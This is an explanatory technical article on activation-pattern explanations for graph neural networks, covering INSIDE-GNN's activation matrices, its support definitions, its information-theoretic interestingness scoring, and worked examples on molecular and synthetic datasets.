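# Activation patterns in graph neural networks: extracting, scoring and testing sets of activated components as explanations

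## Graph neural networks and the problem of explaining them

A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges, and computes a prediction about it. GNNs are commonly used on molecules, with atoms as the nodes and bonds as the edges. Suppose a chemist has a GNN that classifies compounds as mutagenic or non-mutagenic, according to whether they cause mutations in the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. It classifies a new compound as mutagenic, and she wants to know what in the molecule led to that prediction. It may have been a nitro group (a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygens, NO₂), which chemists already link to mutations. It may have been something that merely happened to be common among the mutagenic training examples, in which case she should trust the prediction less. Or it may have been a pattern that chemists have not noticed yet. *What Does My GNN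 Really Capture?* (Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues, 2022) is concerned with this last case, and is written for scientists whose networks already predict well and who hope to learn something about their own field from how the networks do so.

The network outputs a probability for each class, which does not explain the prediction. Activation patterns are one attempt to explain it. Each pattern is a set of values inside the network that are all positive at the same atom, in molecules that the network puts in one class. Interpreting such a set requires knowing where the values come from.

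### How the network computes its prediction

Each node of the graph has a label, here the atom's chemical element. The network takes numerical input, so each label becomes a "one-hot" vector, which has one position per possible element, with a 1 at the atom's own element and 0 elsewhere. Each layer then computes a new vector for every node, called the node's embedding at that layer. Each coordinate of an embedding is called a component.

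The early work on activation patterns used graph convolutional networks, which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced for a different job, sorting documents in citation networks. For a node $v$ at layer $\ell$ the rule is

$$\mathbf{h}_v^{\ell} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\mathbf{W}_\ell \sum_{w \in \mathcal{N}(v)} \frac{e_{w,v}}{\sqrt{d_v d_w}}\;\mathbf{h}_w^{\ell-1}\Big).$$

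$\mathcal{N}(v)$ contains the neighbours of $v$ and also $v$ itself, $e_{w,v}$ is the weight of the edge between $w$ and $v$ (1 in the example below), and $d_v$ is the sum of the edge weights at $v$, counting its link to itself. (Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues (2024), in *On GNN explanability with activation rules*, print $\mathbf{h}_v$ inside the sum. That is a slip, since the vectors to be added are the neighbours'.)

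The layer first divides the previous vector of the node and of each neighbour by $\sqrt{d_v d_w}$, then adds up the results. The division keeps well-connected nodes from dominating the sum. Kipf and Welling chose this form of it because stacking many layers could otherwise make the training signal explode or vanish. The layer then multiplies the sum by the matrix $\mathbf{W}_\ell$, which is learned in training and shared by all nodes. Each row of the matrix produces one component of the result. Finally, ReLU, the rectified linear unit, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

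Consider­ed as a toy example, a chain of three atoms, carbon–nitrogen–oxygen (not a real compound), has degrees 2, 3 and 2 when self-links are counted. In the carbon's sum, its own vector therefore has weight 1/2 and the nitrogen's has weight $1/\sqrt{2\cdot 3} \approx 0.41$. The layer in this example has two components, with rows $(-1, 1, 1)$ and $(1, 0, -2)$ in its matrix.

| Atom | Weighted sum (C, N, O) | After the matrix | After ReLU |
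|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | (0.50, 0.41, 0) | (−0.09, 0.50) | (0, 0.50) |
| Nitrogen | (0.41, 0.33, 0.41) | (0.33, −0.41) | (0.33, 0) |
| Oxygen | (0, 0.41, 0.50) | (0.91, −1.00) | (0.91, 0) |

The first component is positive at the nitrogen and the oxygen, and the second only at the carbon. ReLU makes this division into "on" and "off" clean, and the activation matrix records the division in a table from which all the pattern mining starts.

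After one layer, the carbon's embedding does not depend on what kind of atom is beyond the nitrogen. Replacing the oxygen with a second carbon leaves the first carbon's vector at (0, 0.50). The nitrogen's vector changes from (0.33, 0) to (0, 0.82), and the second layer adds the nitrogen's vector to the carbon's, so the change reaches the carbon after two layers. In general, an embedding at layer $\ell$ depends on the node's ego-graph of radius $\ell$, which is the node together with everything within $\ell$ edges of it. There is a small exception, because the embedding also depends on how many edges the outermost nodes of the ego-graph have. Deleting the oxygen, for example, would lower the nitrogen's degree from 3 to 2 and raise its weight in the carbon's first-layer sum from 0.41 to 0.50.

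The network now has one vector per atom but must produce one prediction per molecule, so it pools the vectors by taking the sum, mean or maximum of each component over all nodes. In the toy chain, the sum is (1.24, 0.50), the mean is (0.41, 0.17) and the maximum is (0.91, 0.50). Unlike the mean, the sum grows with the size of the molecule. A final classifier, usually one or two ordinary layers, turns the pooled vector into class probabilities.

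Pooling also makes the chemist's question hard to answer. The pooled vector no longer shows what each atom contributed, and the classifier then mixes the vector's components.

### Two early ways of explaining a prediction

A post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to a trained network without changing it. *Faithful Explanations for Graph Classification using Logic* (Ragno, Plantevit and Robardet, 2025) contrasts this with self-explainable models, which are designed to make their reasoning readable but need special architectures and more complicated training. Post hoc methods work on existing networks, but the explanation is separate from the network, so someone has to check that the two agree.

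Post hoc methods also differ in what they explain. The chemist may ask why the network classified a particular compound as mutagenic, or what makes it classify compounds as mutagenic in general. Explanations of single predictions are more precise, but she would have to read a great many of them before trusting the model. A general explanation saves her that work but leaves out detail. The 2020 survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* lists many methods for explaining single predictions and only one, XGNN, for explaining whole models.

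For single predictions the reference point was the method of Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*. It searches for a small subgraph $G_S$, with node features $X_S$, that tells as much as possible about the predicted class $Y$:

$$\max_{G_S}\; H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S,\, X = X_S).$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is constant because the network is fixed, so the task is to find the small part of the graph on which the network's prediction is most certain. A graph has exponentially many subgraphs, too many to try, so GNNExplainer instead attaches a number between 0 and 1 to every edge, runs the network on the graph with its edges weighted by these numbers, and adjusts the numbers by gradient descent. One penalty keeps their total small and another pushes each number towards 0 or 1. A threshold then removes the weak edges, and what remains is the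 mask, the part of the graph that the explanation marks as responsible for the prediction. A second mask does the same for node features. Replacing the many subgraphs with one weighted graph assumes that the function is convex, which is not true of neural networks. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this and justify the step by its good results in practice. On a mutagenic molecule, their mask picked out a carbon ring and the groups NH₂ and NO₂.

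*XGNN* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2020) explains a whole model by looking for the graph that gets the highest probability for a chosen class, without starting from any given molecule. A second network, the generator, learns to build such a graph edge by edge, starting from, say, a single carbon atom. At each step it picks an atom in the graph and joins it to another atom already there or to a new one from a list of elements. The GNN under study then scores the result. The reward is the probability of the target class minus the probability expected from uniform guessing, plus the average score of ten trial completions of the graph, with a penalty for breaking rules such as an atom's maximum number of bonds. If the total is negative, the generator undoes the step. Adding an edge is a discrete choice that gradients cannot pass through, so the generator is trained by reinforcement learning.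 For "mutagenic" it produced carbon rings and NO₂ groups, and for "non-mutagenic" it produced graphs full of chlorine. Yuan and colleagues warn that the graphs need not be real compounds, since the limit on bonds was the only chemical rule they built in.

### The complaint against both

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues developed INSIDE-GNN, the activation-pattern method they first described in 2021, in response to these two methods. Their main objection is that both build explanations from the network's outputs, one by feeding it altered graphs and the other by feeding it invented graphs. Neither examines the embeddings between input and output, where the network builds whatever features it uses.

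GNNExplainer and XGNN query the trained network from outside, but PGExplainer, a mask method, also uses the network's own node embeddings. Luo and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* as a faster successor to GNNExplainer. It uses the embeddings only to compute masks and does not identify what any component represents. Querying from outside also has the advantage of measuring how the output actually changes when the input changes.

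The second objection is that users tend to take everything inside a mask as a reason for the prediction. But a feature inside the mask may be just as common outside it, in which case its presence there explains little. Luo and colleagues describe a closely related problem. Carbon rings occur in both mutagenic and non-mutagenic molecules, so a ring alone cannot separate the two classes, yet in their example GNNExplainer's mask for a mutagenic molecule contained the carbon rings and only part of an NO₂ group. Ying and colleagues had counted the ring in their own example as a success. Both interpretations go beyond what the mask shows. A ring that is useless alone might still matter to the network in combination with a nitro group. Testing this requires a comparison across many graphs, which mining patterns over a whole dataset provides.

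XGNN faces a different objection, that one graph per class is too few when a class has several causes. Yuan and colleagues' own results give this some support. They found chlorine throughout the "non-mutagenic" graphs, then started the generator from other atoms and obtained graphs with chlorine that the network classified as mutagenic. They took this as a possible flaw in the network, but it could equally mean that no single graph summarizes what the network does with chlorine.

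### The test data

INSIDE-GNN's experiments use six datasets, most of which reappear throughout the later work. For each dataset, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues trained a three-layer network with 20 components per layer on 80% of the graphs, and kept 10% for tuning and 10% for testing.

| Dataset | What a graph is | What the class records | Graphs | Class sizes (negative / positive) | Average nodes | Test accuracy |
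|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | synthetic | 5-cycle or "house" | 1,000 | 500 / 500 | 25 | 97% |
| AIDS | molecule | activity against HIV | 2,000 | 400 / 1,600 | 16 | 99% |
| BBBP | molecule | passage into the brain | 1,640 | 389 / 1,251 | 24 | 79% |
| Mutagen | molecule | mutagenicity | 4,337 | 2,401 / 1,936 | 30 | 79% |
| DD | protein | enzyme or not | 1,168 | 681 / 487 | 268 | 69% |
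| Proteins | protein | enzyme or not | 1,113 | 663 / 450 | 39 | 77% |

"Negative" and "positive" are only class codes, and for Mutagen the paper does not state which of them means mutagenic. The dataset's name is also used inconsistently. *Molecular Representation Learning via Heterogeneous Motif Graph Neural Networks* (2022) lists MUTAG, with 188 nitro compounds, and Mutagenicity as separate datasets, but Ying and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both call the set of 4,337 molecules MUTAG. XGNN's results seem to come from the smaller set, since its molecules average 18 atoms rather than 30. BBBP, which records whether a compound crosses the blood–brain barrier, has 2,039 molecules in the version used by *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025), about 400 more than here. In Proteins, each node is a secondary structure element (a stretch of the folded chain)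 rather than an atom, and edges connect elements that are neighbours in the sequence or in space, according to the survey *Graph Kernels* (2019).

Patterns mined from the BBBP and DD networks may accurately describe what the networks learned and still be of little use to a biologist, because the networks' accuracy is limited. In BBBP, 76% of all molecules belong to the larger class, so a program that always predicted that class would get only about four fewer of the 164 test molecules right than the network does. The DD network reaches 93% accuracy on its training graphs but 69% on new ones.

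The data can also be a problem, because earlier research found that some graph-learning tasks can be solved without the edges. *No Metric to Rule Them All* (Coupette, Wayland and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing a dataset's edges, adding all possible ones or scrambling them, then retraining the model to see whether performance changes. If it does not, an explanation that gives a ring or a chain as the reason for a class is suspect, because counting atoms might have been enough to predict the class.

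BA-2Motifs avoids this, which is one reason it is still used; *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses it with the same 1,000 graphs. Luo and colleagues built it by attaching one of two small shapes to each random graph, either a ring of five nodes or a "house" (a square with a triangular roof). The shape alone decides the class, so explanations can be checked against it. However, the network does not necessarily use the whole shape to predict the class. A house is a ring of five nodes with one extra edge, so a network could classify every graph correctly by detecting the triangle that this edge creates, without representing the five-node ring.

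## Recording which components are activated and counting patterns

In INSIDE-GNN, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues first build an activation matrix for each layer of the trained network. The matrix has a row for every node of every graph and a column for every component of the layer. An entry is 1 if the component is above zero at that node and 0 otherwise. For the chain of carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, the rows are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 0). Real matrices have many more rows than columns. If all 4,337 molecules of Mutagen are included, the matrix for a layer of 20 components has about 131,000 rows.

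Each row also lists the graph that the node belongs to and the class that the network predicted for that graph. Because this is the prediction and not the true label, the patterns reflect how the network classifies graphs, including its mistakes. *ActiMine-GNN*, which Raj and Mileo presented at a workshop in October 2025, builds the same kind of matrix but ranks patterns by their association with a class $y_i$ that comes with the graph. The paper does not make clear whether $y_i$ is the prediction or the true label. If it is the true label, as the notation suggests, a pattern could be closely associated with the molecules' true classes but explain the network's predictions poorly. The predicted and true classes differ for about a fifth of the test molecules in BBBP, one of the paper's datasets.

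### When a node activates a pattern

An activation pattern is a set of components of one layer. A node activates the pattern when every component in the set is above zero at that node, whatever the other components are doing. An activation rule, written $A \to c$, pairs a pattern $A$ with a predicted class $c$. Its support is the set of graphs that the network assigns to $c$ and that contain at least one node activating the pattern:

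$$\mathrm{Supp}(A \to c) = \{G_i : \text{some node of } G_i \text{ activates } A, \text{ and } \mathrm{GNN}(G_i) = c\}.$$

(The 2021 working paper, *On GNN explanability with activation patterns*, speaks of patterns throughout where the journal version speaks of rules.)

The papers write a pattern as a string of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each component in the set. A 0 means that the component can have any value, but it is easy to misread as "off". *Improving the quality of rule-based GNN explanations* (Kamal, Vincent and colleagues, 2022) restates the definition so that the node's row must equal the string at every position. *In pursuit of the hidden features of GNN's internal representations* (Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues, 2022) gives the same condition. Read literally, this condition requires every component outside the pattern to be off.

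This is probably a slip in the wording. Further on, Kamal and colleagues build their masks from the nodes that activate all the components of a rule, without mentioning the other components. In *What Does My GNN Really Capture?*, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues also use the looser condition, which they write as an implication: if a component is in the rule, it must be above zero at the node.

Anyone reimplementing the method from the stricter wording would get very different results. Under an exact match, each node activates only one pattern, its own row. Under the looser condition, a node with ten activated components activates all 1,023 non-empty subsets of them. The looser condition also helps with searching, because adding a component to a pattern never adds nodes to the set that activates it.

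### A worked example with four graphs

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues illustrate the definitions with four small graphs and a third layer of six components. The network assigns $G_1$ and $G_2$ to class 1, and $G_3$ and $G_4$ to class 0. These are the components above zero at each node:

| Graph | Class | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 | Node 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $G_1$ | 1 | 1, 2, 6 | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 6 | 2, 6 | 3, 5 | – |
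| $G_2$ | 1 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 3, 5, 6 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 3, 5 | 3, 5, 6 | – |
| $G_3$ | 0 | none | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 4, 5 | 5 | 2, 5, 6 | – |
| $G_4$ | 0 | 2, 6 | 3, 4, 5 | 2, 6 | 2, 6 | 3, 5 | 2 |

Nodes 1 and 3 of $G_1$ activate the pattern {1, 6}, and so does node 2 of $G_2$, where components 3 and 5 are also active. No node of $G_3$ or $G_4$ activates it. The rule {1, 6} → 1 therefore has two graphs in its support, through three nodes. If matches had to be exact, its support would be empty, because no row of the table is exactly {1, 6}.

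The pattern {3, 5} occurs in all four graphs, so its presence does not help predict the class. But the number of nodes that activate it varies from one in $G_3$ to all five in $G_2$.

### Five quantities under similar names

"Support" and "frequency" can refer to several different quantities, and the two patterns come out differently on each of them:

| Quantity | {1, 6} | {3, 5} |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes that activate the pattern, of 21 | 3 | 10 |
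| Graphs that contain such a node, of 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Such graphs in class 1 / class 0 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 2 |
| Pattern count in $G_1, G_2, G_3, G_4$ | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 2, 5, 1, 2 |
| Share of each graph's nodes | 40%, 20%, 0%, 0% | 40%, 100%, 20%, 33% |

The rules {1, 6} → 1 and {3, 5} → 1 have the same support, $G_1$ and $G_2$. Only the class 0 graphs reveal that one pattern is specific to class 1 and the other is everywhere. A support figure therefore means little without the figure for the same pattern in the other class. On BA-2Motifs, for example, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues found a pattern of six components in 474 graphs that the network classified as houses and in 16 that it classified as five-node rings. (For their best ring pattern they print 137 graphs in both classes. That would make it useless for telling the classes apart by presence, so one of the two numbers is probably a misprint.)

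Unequal class sizes distort the comparison further. The AIDS dataset has 1,600 graphs in one class and 400 in the other. A pattern present in half of the larger class and all of the smaller one would occur in 800 graphs of the larger class and 400 of the smaller, so raw counts would wrongly link it to the larger class. INSIDE-GNN ranks rules by an interest score that includes weights to offset this imbalance.

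Counting the graphs that contain a pattern also favours patterns in large graphs, since one matching node is enough for a graph to count. If a pattern occurred independently at each node with a probability of 1%, a 16-atom molecule from the AIDS dataset would have a 15% chance of containing it, and a 268-node protein from DD would have a 93% chance. Real activations are not independent, because neighbouring nodes have overlapping ego-graphs, but the effect of size remains. If the graphs of one class are generally larger, a pattern can look specific to that class even if it is unrelated to it.

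Counting nodes across the whole dataset can hide a rare pattern that distinguishes the classes. Raj and Mileo define support as the fraction of all nodes that activate a pattern, and they discard patterns below a minimum that they choose between 1% and 10%. If exactly one node in every house graph of BA-2Motifs activated a pattern, and no node in any other graph did, the pattern would identify the class perfectly. But it would account for only 500 of 25,000 nodes, or 2%, so a minimum of 3% would discard it before anyone looked at the classes.

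The pattern count, the number of nodes in a graph that activate the pattern, captures some of the information that presence misses. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues observe that a rule that does not separate the classes by presence can separate them well with a condition on its count, and they used counts when training decision trees to reproduce the network's predictions. But their definition of a rule does not allow such a condition, and they leave adding one to future work.

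A count is a number of nodes, but it is easily mistaken for a number of structures. A nitro group might activate a pattern at its nitrogen and both oxygens, so a count of three could come from one nitro group or from three different places in the molecule. Counts also tend to increase with graph size. In the toy example, $G_1$ and $G_4$ both have a count of 2 for {3, 5} but belong to different classes, so no cut-off on the count classifies all four graphs correctly. $G_4$ has one more node than $G_1$, however, and dividing each count by the number of nodes in the graph gives 40% and 100% for class 1 and 20% and 33% for class 0. Any cut-off between 33% and 40% then separates the classes.

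The share of a graph's nodes that activate a pattern is a poor measure when a single occurrence of the pattern matters. Suppose one nitro group is enough for a model to predict "mutagenic". The three atoms that activate its pattern make up 25% of a 12-atom molecule but only 5% of a 60-atom one, so a cut-off between those two values would miss the larger molecule.

The way a network pools its embeddings can help in choosing between shares and counts. For a single component of the last layer, mean pooling gives the share of nodes where the component is on, multiplied by its average value at those nodes, so shares are the more natural description. Sum pooling gives the number of such nodes multiplied by the same average, which makes counts more natural. Maximum pooling gives a positive result whenever the component is on at any node. This guidance applies only to single components, because pooling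 handles each one separately and doesn't preserve which were on at the same node.

Raj and Mileo use mean pooling, so they define a graph's features as shares of its nodes, but they write their rules with counts, such as "at least one node activates pattern 13". A count of at least one is equivalent to a share above zero. The higher cut-offs they mention, two or three nodes, are equivalent to fixed shares only if all the graphs have the same size.

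### Zero or a higher threshold

Zero is the obvious threshold for a network with ReLU, because a component at zero passes nothing on to the next layer. It is less useful for a component that is slightly positive almost everywhere, because the component's column is then nearly all ones. Raj and Mileo allow a separate threshold for each component, chosen on validation data, with zero as a special case.

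Whether a higher activation threshold helps depends on the pattern. In the toy example, if a component counts as activated only above 0.1, the counts for {3, 5} change from 2, 5, 1, 2 to 2, 3, 0, 1, and a count of two or more now identifies class 1. The same threshold hurts {1, 6} because component 1 was exactly 0.1 at two of its three nodes. That pattern remains only at node 3 of $G_1$ and no longer occurs in $G_2$.

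Tuning also gives researchers many more choices. A network with three layers of 20 components has up to 60 thresholds to set, and each combination gives a different matrix to mine. Raj and Mileo say in their abstract that they study robustness to the threshold, but they report neither the values they chose nor results for other values. They do acknowledge that performance can depend on such settings.

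### One layer at a time

INSIDE-GNN builds a matrix for each layer and mines each one separately. It could in principle join the three matrices side by side, since a row stands for the same node in all of them, but 60 columns allow about $10^{18}$ patterns, compared with about a million for each layer of 20. With separate mining, no rule can combine components from different layers, and a feature that the network builds early and carries forward may appear repeatedly. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues list this repetition as a limitation and suggest treating earlier layers as already known when mining later ones.

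Across the six datasets, several nodes of a graph usually activate the same rule, and rules from the first layer tend to involve more nodes than rules from later layers. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues suggest that the first layer captures common features of a node's immediate surroundings. That fits how the network computes, because many atoms in a molecule share both their element and the elements of their neighbours, so they get nearly the same embedding at layer 1 and activate the same patterns, whereas surroundings of radius 3 vary more.

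A larger radius could equally have raised the numbers, because more atoms have a given nitro group within reach at layer 3 than at layer 1. The comparison also covers only the rules INSIDE-GNN selected, at most ten per layer and class, so the drop may partly reflect how the method selects rules.

### Patterns with switched-off components

An INSIDE-GNN pattern can require components to be on but cannot require any to be off. In the toy example, every pattern that occurs in $G_4$ also occurs in $G_1$, which belongs to the other class, so no pattern can identify $G_4$ by its presence. The condition "component 2 on and component 6 off" identifies $G_4$ because it holds only at node 6 of that graph.

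Kamal and colleagues tried patterns in which each component is activated, non-activated or "loose" (unconstrained). With 20 components, this raises the number of possible patterns from about a million to about 3.5 billion. Searching for these patterns improved the total interest score of the rules they found on BA-2Motifs. On AIDS, it beat their other approximate searches but not the exhaustive search over activated components alone, and on BBBP it brought no improvement. On Mutagen, one of the two search methods was too slow to finish. They concluded that they could not tell from these experiments whether non-activated components are worth including.

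A component being off at one node also differs from a pattern being absent from the whole graph. A chemist who suspects that the network classifies molecules as non-mutagenic because they have no nitro group needs a condition that describes absence from the whole graph. Pattern counts can express this condition as a count of zero, without changing the patterns.

### What the zeros and ones leave out

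Raj and Mileo give three reasons for reducing embeddings to zeros and ones. Fast algorithms for finding frequent sets need data in this form, the reduction removes arbitrary differences of scale between layers and graphs, and the resulting rules have crisp conditions. However, some of the differences it removes are not arbitrary. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues call the activation matrix the trace of the process by which the network classifies graphs. This overstates what the matrix records, because it omits the sizes of the activations and the weights that the next layer applies to them.

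Their argument for the cut at zero has the same gap. They start from the claim that a component with a high value plays a role in the decision, then extend it to all components above zero. A value of 0.01 is above zero without being high, and its effect depends on the weights that follow, so a separate test is needed to determine whether the network uses an activated component. In the carbon–nitrogen–oxygen chain, the nitrogen and the oxygen have identical rows in the activation matrix, but the first component is 0.33 at the nitrogen and 0.91 at the oxygen, so the oxygen contributes almost three times as much to that component's pooled sum.

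## Scoring patterns

A layer of 20 components allows about a million patterns, and INSIDE-GNN keeps at most ten of them per class. Keeping the most frequent ones would not work, because common components produce many common combinations. Suppose six components are each on at 90% of the nodes, independently of each other. All six are then on together at 53% of the nodes, so each of the 57 patterns made from two or more of them occurs at more than half of the nodes. Someone who knows the six percentages would learn nothing new from these patterns. De Bie (2010), in *Maximum entropy models and subjective interestingness*, makes the same point about databases in general, where items that are frequent separately should be expected to occur together often.

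Patterns that do distinguish the classes also come in large numbers. The six-component pattern that INSIDE-GNN found in 474 "house" graphs of BA-2Motifs contains 62 smaller patterns, all present in at least those 474 graphs. Kamal and colleagues call this problem "pattern flooding".

### Confidence and lift

Two standard measures take the class into account. The confidence of a rule $A \to c$ is the share of the graphs containing $A$ that the network assigns to $c$. Lift is the confidence divided by the share of all graphs that the network assigns to $c$.

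Suppose a pattern occurs in 100 graphs of the AIDS dataset and 80 of them belong to the larger class. Its confidence for that class is 80%, but 80% of all the graphs belong to that class, so the lift is 1 and the pattern carries no information about the class. If 50 of the 100 graphs belonged to the smaller class instead, the confidence for that class would be 50%, but the lift would be 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

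Lift corrects for unequal classes but does not account for the amount of evidence. A pattern that occurs in only one graph, which belongs to the smaller class, has a lift of 5. This is higher than the lift of 3.75 for a pattern found in 300 graphs of that class and 100 of the other. A minimum support would remove such rare patterns but not redundant ones. Confidence and lift are computed for each pattern separately, so the 62 sub-patterns of a good pattern may all score well. De Bie calls support and confidence objective measures because they depend only on the data. A measure that penalizes repetition must also depend on what the user has already learned.

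### Surprise relative to what is already known

*An Information Theoretic Framework for Data Mining* (De Bie, 2011) treats data mining as communication, in which an algorithm sends patterns to a person who cannot go through all the data herself. A probability distribution represents her initial expectations about the data. A pattern is any statement that rules out some of the possibilities, and its value is its self-information, which is minus the logarithm of its probability under that distribution. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, so a pattern with a probability of 1/8 carries 3 bits, and one she was already sure of carries none. Once she has seen a pattern, the distribution changes to make it certain, so repeating it or sending one of its consequences gives her no new information. Later papers call this framework FORSIED.

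Patterns also take effort to absorb. De Bie lets the user represent this effort by assigning a description length to every possible pattern in advance, and allows several ways of weighing information against length. A user with limited patience could take the most informative pattern below a maximum length, while one who wants to know the whole dataset should subtract the length from the information. De Bie's 2010 paper divides the information by the length, and INSIDE-GNN does the same.

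Subtraction is close to a rival approach, the minimum description length principle, which looks for the patterns that give the shortest overall description of the data. *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining* (Galbrun, 2020) surveys the use of this principle to select compact sets of patterns. De Bie objects that compression-based methods usually ignore what the user already believes.

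### The background model

INSIDE-GNN's background model gives each cell of the activation matrix a probability of being 1. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues assume that the user knows how many nodes activate each component (the column totals) and how many components each node activates (the row totals). The probabilities have to add up to these totals. Many sets of probabilities would, and the model uses the one with the highest entropy, because any other would contain information that nobody supplied. For a table of zeros and ones, De Bie shows that this gives a logistic formula:

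$$P(H[v,k]=1) = \frac{e^{\,r_v + c_k}}{1 + e^{\,r_v + c_k}}.$$

Each node $v$ has a number $r_v$ and each component $k$ has a number $c_k$, and a standard optimization finds the values that reproduce the totals. De Bie points out that psychologists use the same formula, called the Rasch model, for the probability that a person answers a test question correctly. There, $r_v$ is the person's ability and $c_k$ reflects how easy the question is. One more activation is not very surprising for a node that activates many components, just as one more correct answer is not very surprising from an able student.

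Fitting the model takes little compute because nodes with the same total have the same $r_v$. A row of 20 components can have only 21 totals, from 0 to 20, so the model needs at most 41 numbers for the 131,000 rows of Mutagen. An explicit formula also makes it possible to score patterns during a search. An older method, swap randomization, shuffles the matrix many times without changing its row and column totals and counts how often a pattern is at least as frequent as in the real data. With 1,000 shuffles it cannot distinguish between probabilities below 1 in 1,000, and De Bie considers it too slow to apply to every candidate in a search.

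For the four small graphs and six components of the earlier example, the fitted probabilities are as follows.

| Components activated at the node | Component 1 | Component 3 or 6 | Component 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 39% | 56% |
| 3 | 29% | 58% | 74% |
| 4 | 47% | 75% | 86% |

Component 5 is on at 13 of the 21 nodes and component 1 is on at only 5, so finding component 1 on is always more surprising.

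De Bie also allows the background distribution to describe whatever aspects of the data the user is not interested in. This interpretation suits these probabilities better than calling them a chemist's expectations, since a chemist has no idea how often component 1 of a hidden layer is on. She only needs to agree that a pattern which follows from the totals is not worth reporting.

### From surprise to a score

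The information content of a rule is a sum over the graphs in its support. Several nodes of a graph may activate the pattern, and INSIDE-GNN counts only the most surprising one:

$$IC(A \to c) = \sum_{G_i \in \mathrm{Supp}(A \to c)} \;\max_{\substack{v \in G_i \\ v \text{ activates } A}} \;\sum_{k \in A} -\log_2 P(H[v,k]=1).$$

The formula in Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues takes the maximum over all nodes of the graph, which would include the surprise of nodes that do not activate the rule. Their numerical example uses only nodes that activate it, and Kamal and colleagues add this condition to the formula but leave out the minus sign.

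The description length is $0.6\,|A| + 1$, where $|A|$ is the number of components in the pattern. Dividing the information content by it gives the subjective interestingness:

$$SI(A \to c) = \frac{IC(A \to c)}{0.6\,|A| + 1}.$$

A pattern could be very surprising and equally common in both classes, so the final score, which the papers call SI_SG, subtracts its interestingness for the other class:

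$$SI\_SG(A \to c) = \omega_c\, SI(A \to c) - \omega_{1-c}\, SI(A \to 1-c).$$

The weights offset unequal class sizes. The larger class has a weight of 1, and the smaller has a weight equal to the ratio of the larger size to the smaller, which is 4 on the AIDS data. If a pattern in that data appeared in 800 graphs of the larger class and all 400 of the smaller, and was equally surprising in each, its weighted counts would be 800 and 1,600, so the score would correctly link it to the smaller class.

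INSIDE-GNN adds the subtraction to De Bie's framework. For data with class labels, De Bie suggests modelling the labels, so that a pattern is informative if it changes the user's expectations about the label. INSIDE-GNN instead models the activations and then compares the classes. Its score is therefore a difference between two amounts of surprise about activations, not the number of bits that a pattern provides about the prediction.

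### A worked example with an update

An invented dataset has two classes of equal size, so both weights are 1. Component $a$ has a probability of 0.25 at every node, and components $b$ and $c$ each have a probability of 0.5. An activation of $a$ therefore counts as 2 bits, and an activation of $b$ or $c$ counts as 1 bit. In each of three class 1 graphs, a single node activates all three components. In one class 0 graph, a single node activates $a$ and $b$ but not $c$.

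| Pattern | Bits per graph | Graphs in class 1 / class 0 | Description length | Score for class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 3 | 3 / 1 | 2.2 | (9 − 3)/2.2 = 2.73 |
| {a, b, c} | 4 | 3 / 0 | 2.8 | 12/2.8 = 4.29 |

INSIDE-GNN selects {a, b, c} first. It then sets the probabilities of $a$, $b$ and $c$ to 1 at the three supporting nodes, so they now contribute 0 bits there. The score of {a, b} falls to (0 − 3)/2.2 = −1.36 because only the class 0 graph still contributes to it. The smaller pattern, which nearly duplicated the larger one, can no longer be chosen for class 1.

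Suppose a fourth component, $d$, has a probability of 0.25 and is on in two other graphs of class 1 and in none of class 0. Its score is 4/1.6 = 2.5. The update moves $d$ above {a, b}, so the second rule describes something new.

The update removes a near-copy's score only at the nodes where the chosen pattern holds. If one of the three graphs had another node with $a$ and $b$ on and $c$ off, {a, b} would still score 3 bits there. The papers differ on which nodes to update. In *What Does My GNN Really Capture?*, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues refer to the supporting nodes, which by their definition are in graphs of the rule's own class. The journal version's definition covers every node that activates the pattern. The difference doesn't affect {a, b, c}, which occurs in only one class. For a rule that occurs in both classes, the journal version's update brings the score to zero, as intended,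 while the narrower update leaves it below zero.

Updating in both classes can raise a pattern's score after another is chosen, because less is subtracted for the other class. De Bie proved that always taking the best remaining pattern collects at least 63% of the information that any set of the same total length could provide. His proof requires that a pattern's value never rise as others are chosen, so it does not apply here.

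### Scoring the four small graphs

In $G_1$, the nodes that activate {1, 6} have three active components, so the pattern is worth 2.6 bits. In $G_2$, the node that activates it has four active components, and the pattern is worth 1.5 bits. There is nothing to subtract for class 0, so the score is (2.6 + 1.5)/2.2 = 1.9.

The pattern {3, 5}, present in all four graphs, has a confidence of 50% and a lift of 1. Its score for class 1 is still positive (0.7) because the pattern is worth 2.2 bits in each of $G_1$, $G_2$ and $G_4$ but only 0.6 bits in $G_3$. The one node that activates it in $G_3$ has four active components, which makes any two of them less surprising. A pattern can therefore have a positive score even if it is equally common in both classes, which helps to explain why Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues found that some of the selected rules occur about equally often in both. They interpret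 such rules as general properties of the graphs.

The paper calculates 3.13 for {1, 6} on the same graphs, but its printed probabilities do not match the graphs. Component 1 is on at 5 nodes, yet the first column of probabilities adds up to about 13.6. The columns appear to run from the most common component to the rarest instead of from 1 to 6. No component is on at node 1 of $G_3$, so its probabilities should all be zero, but the printed ones add up to more than 1. The rows are also proportional to each other, which the logistic formula would not produce.

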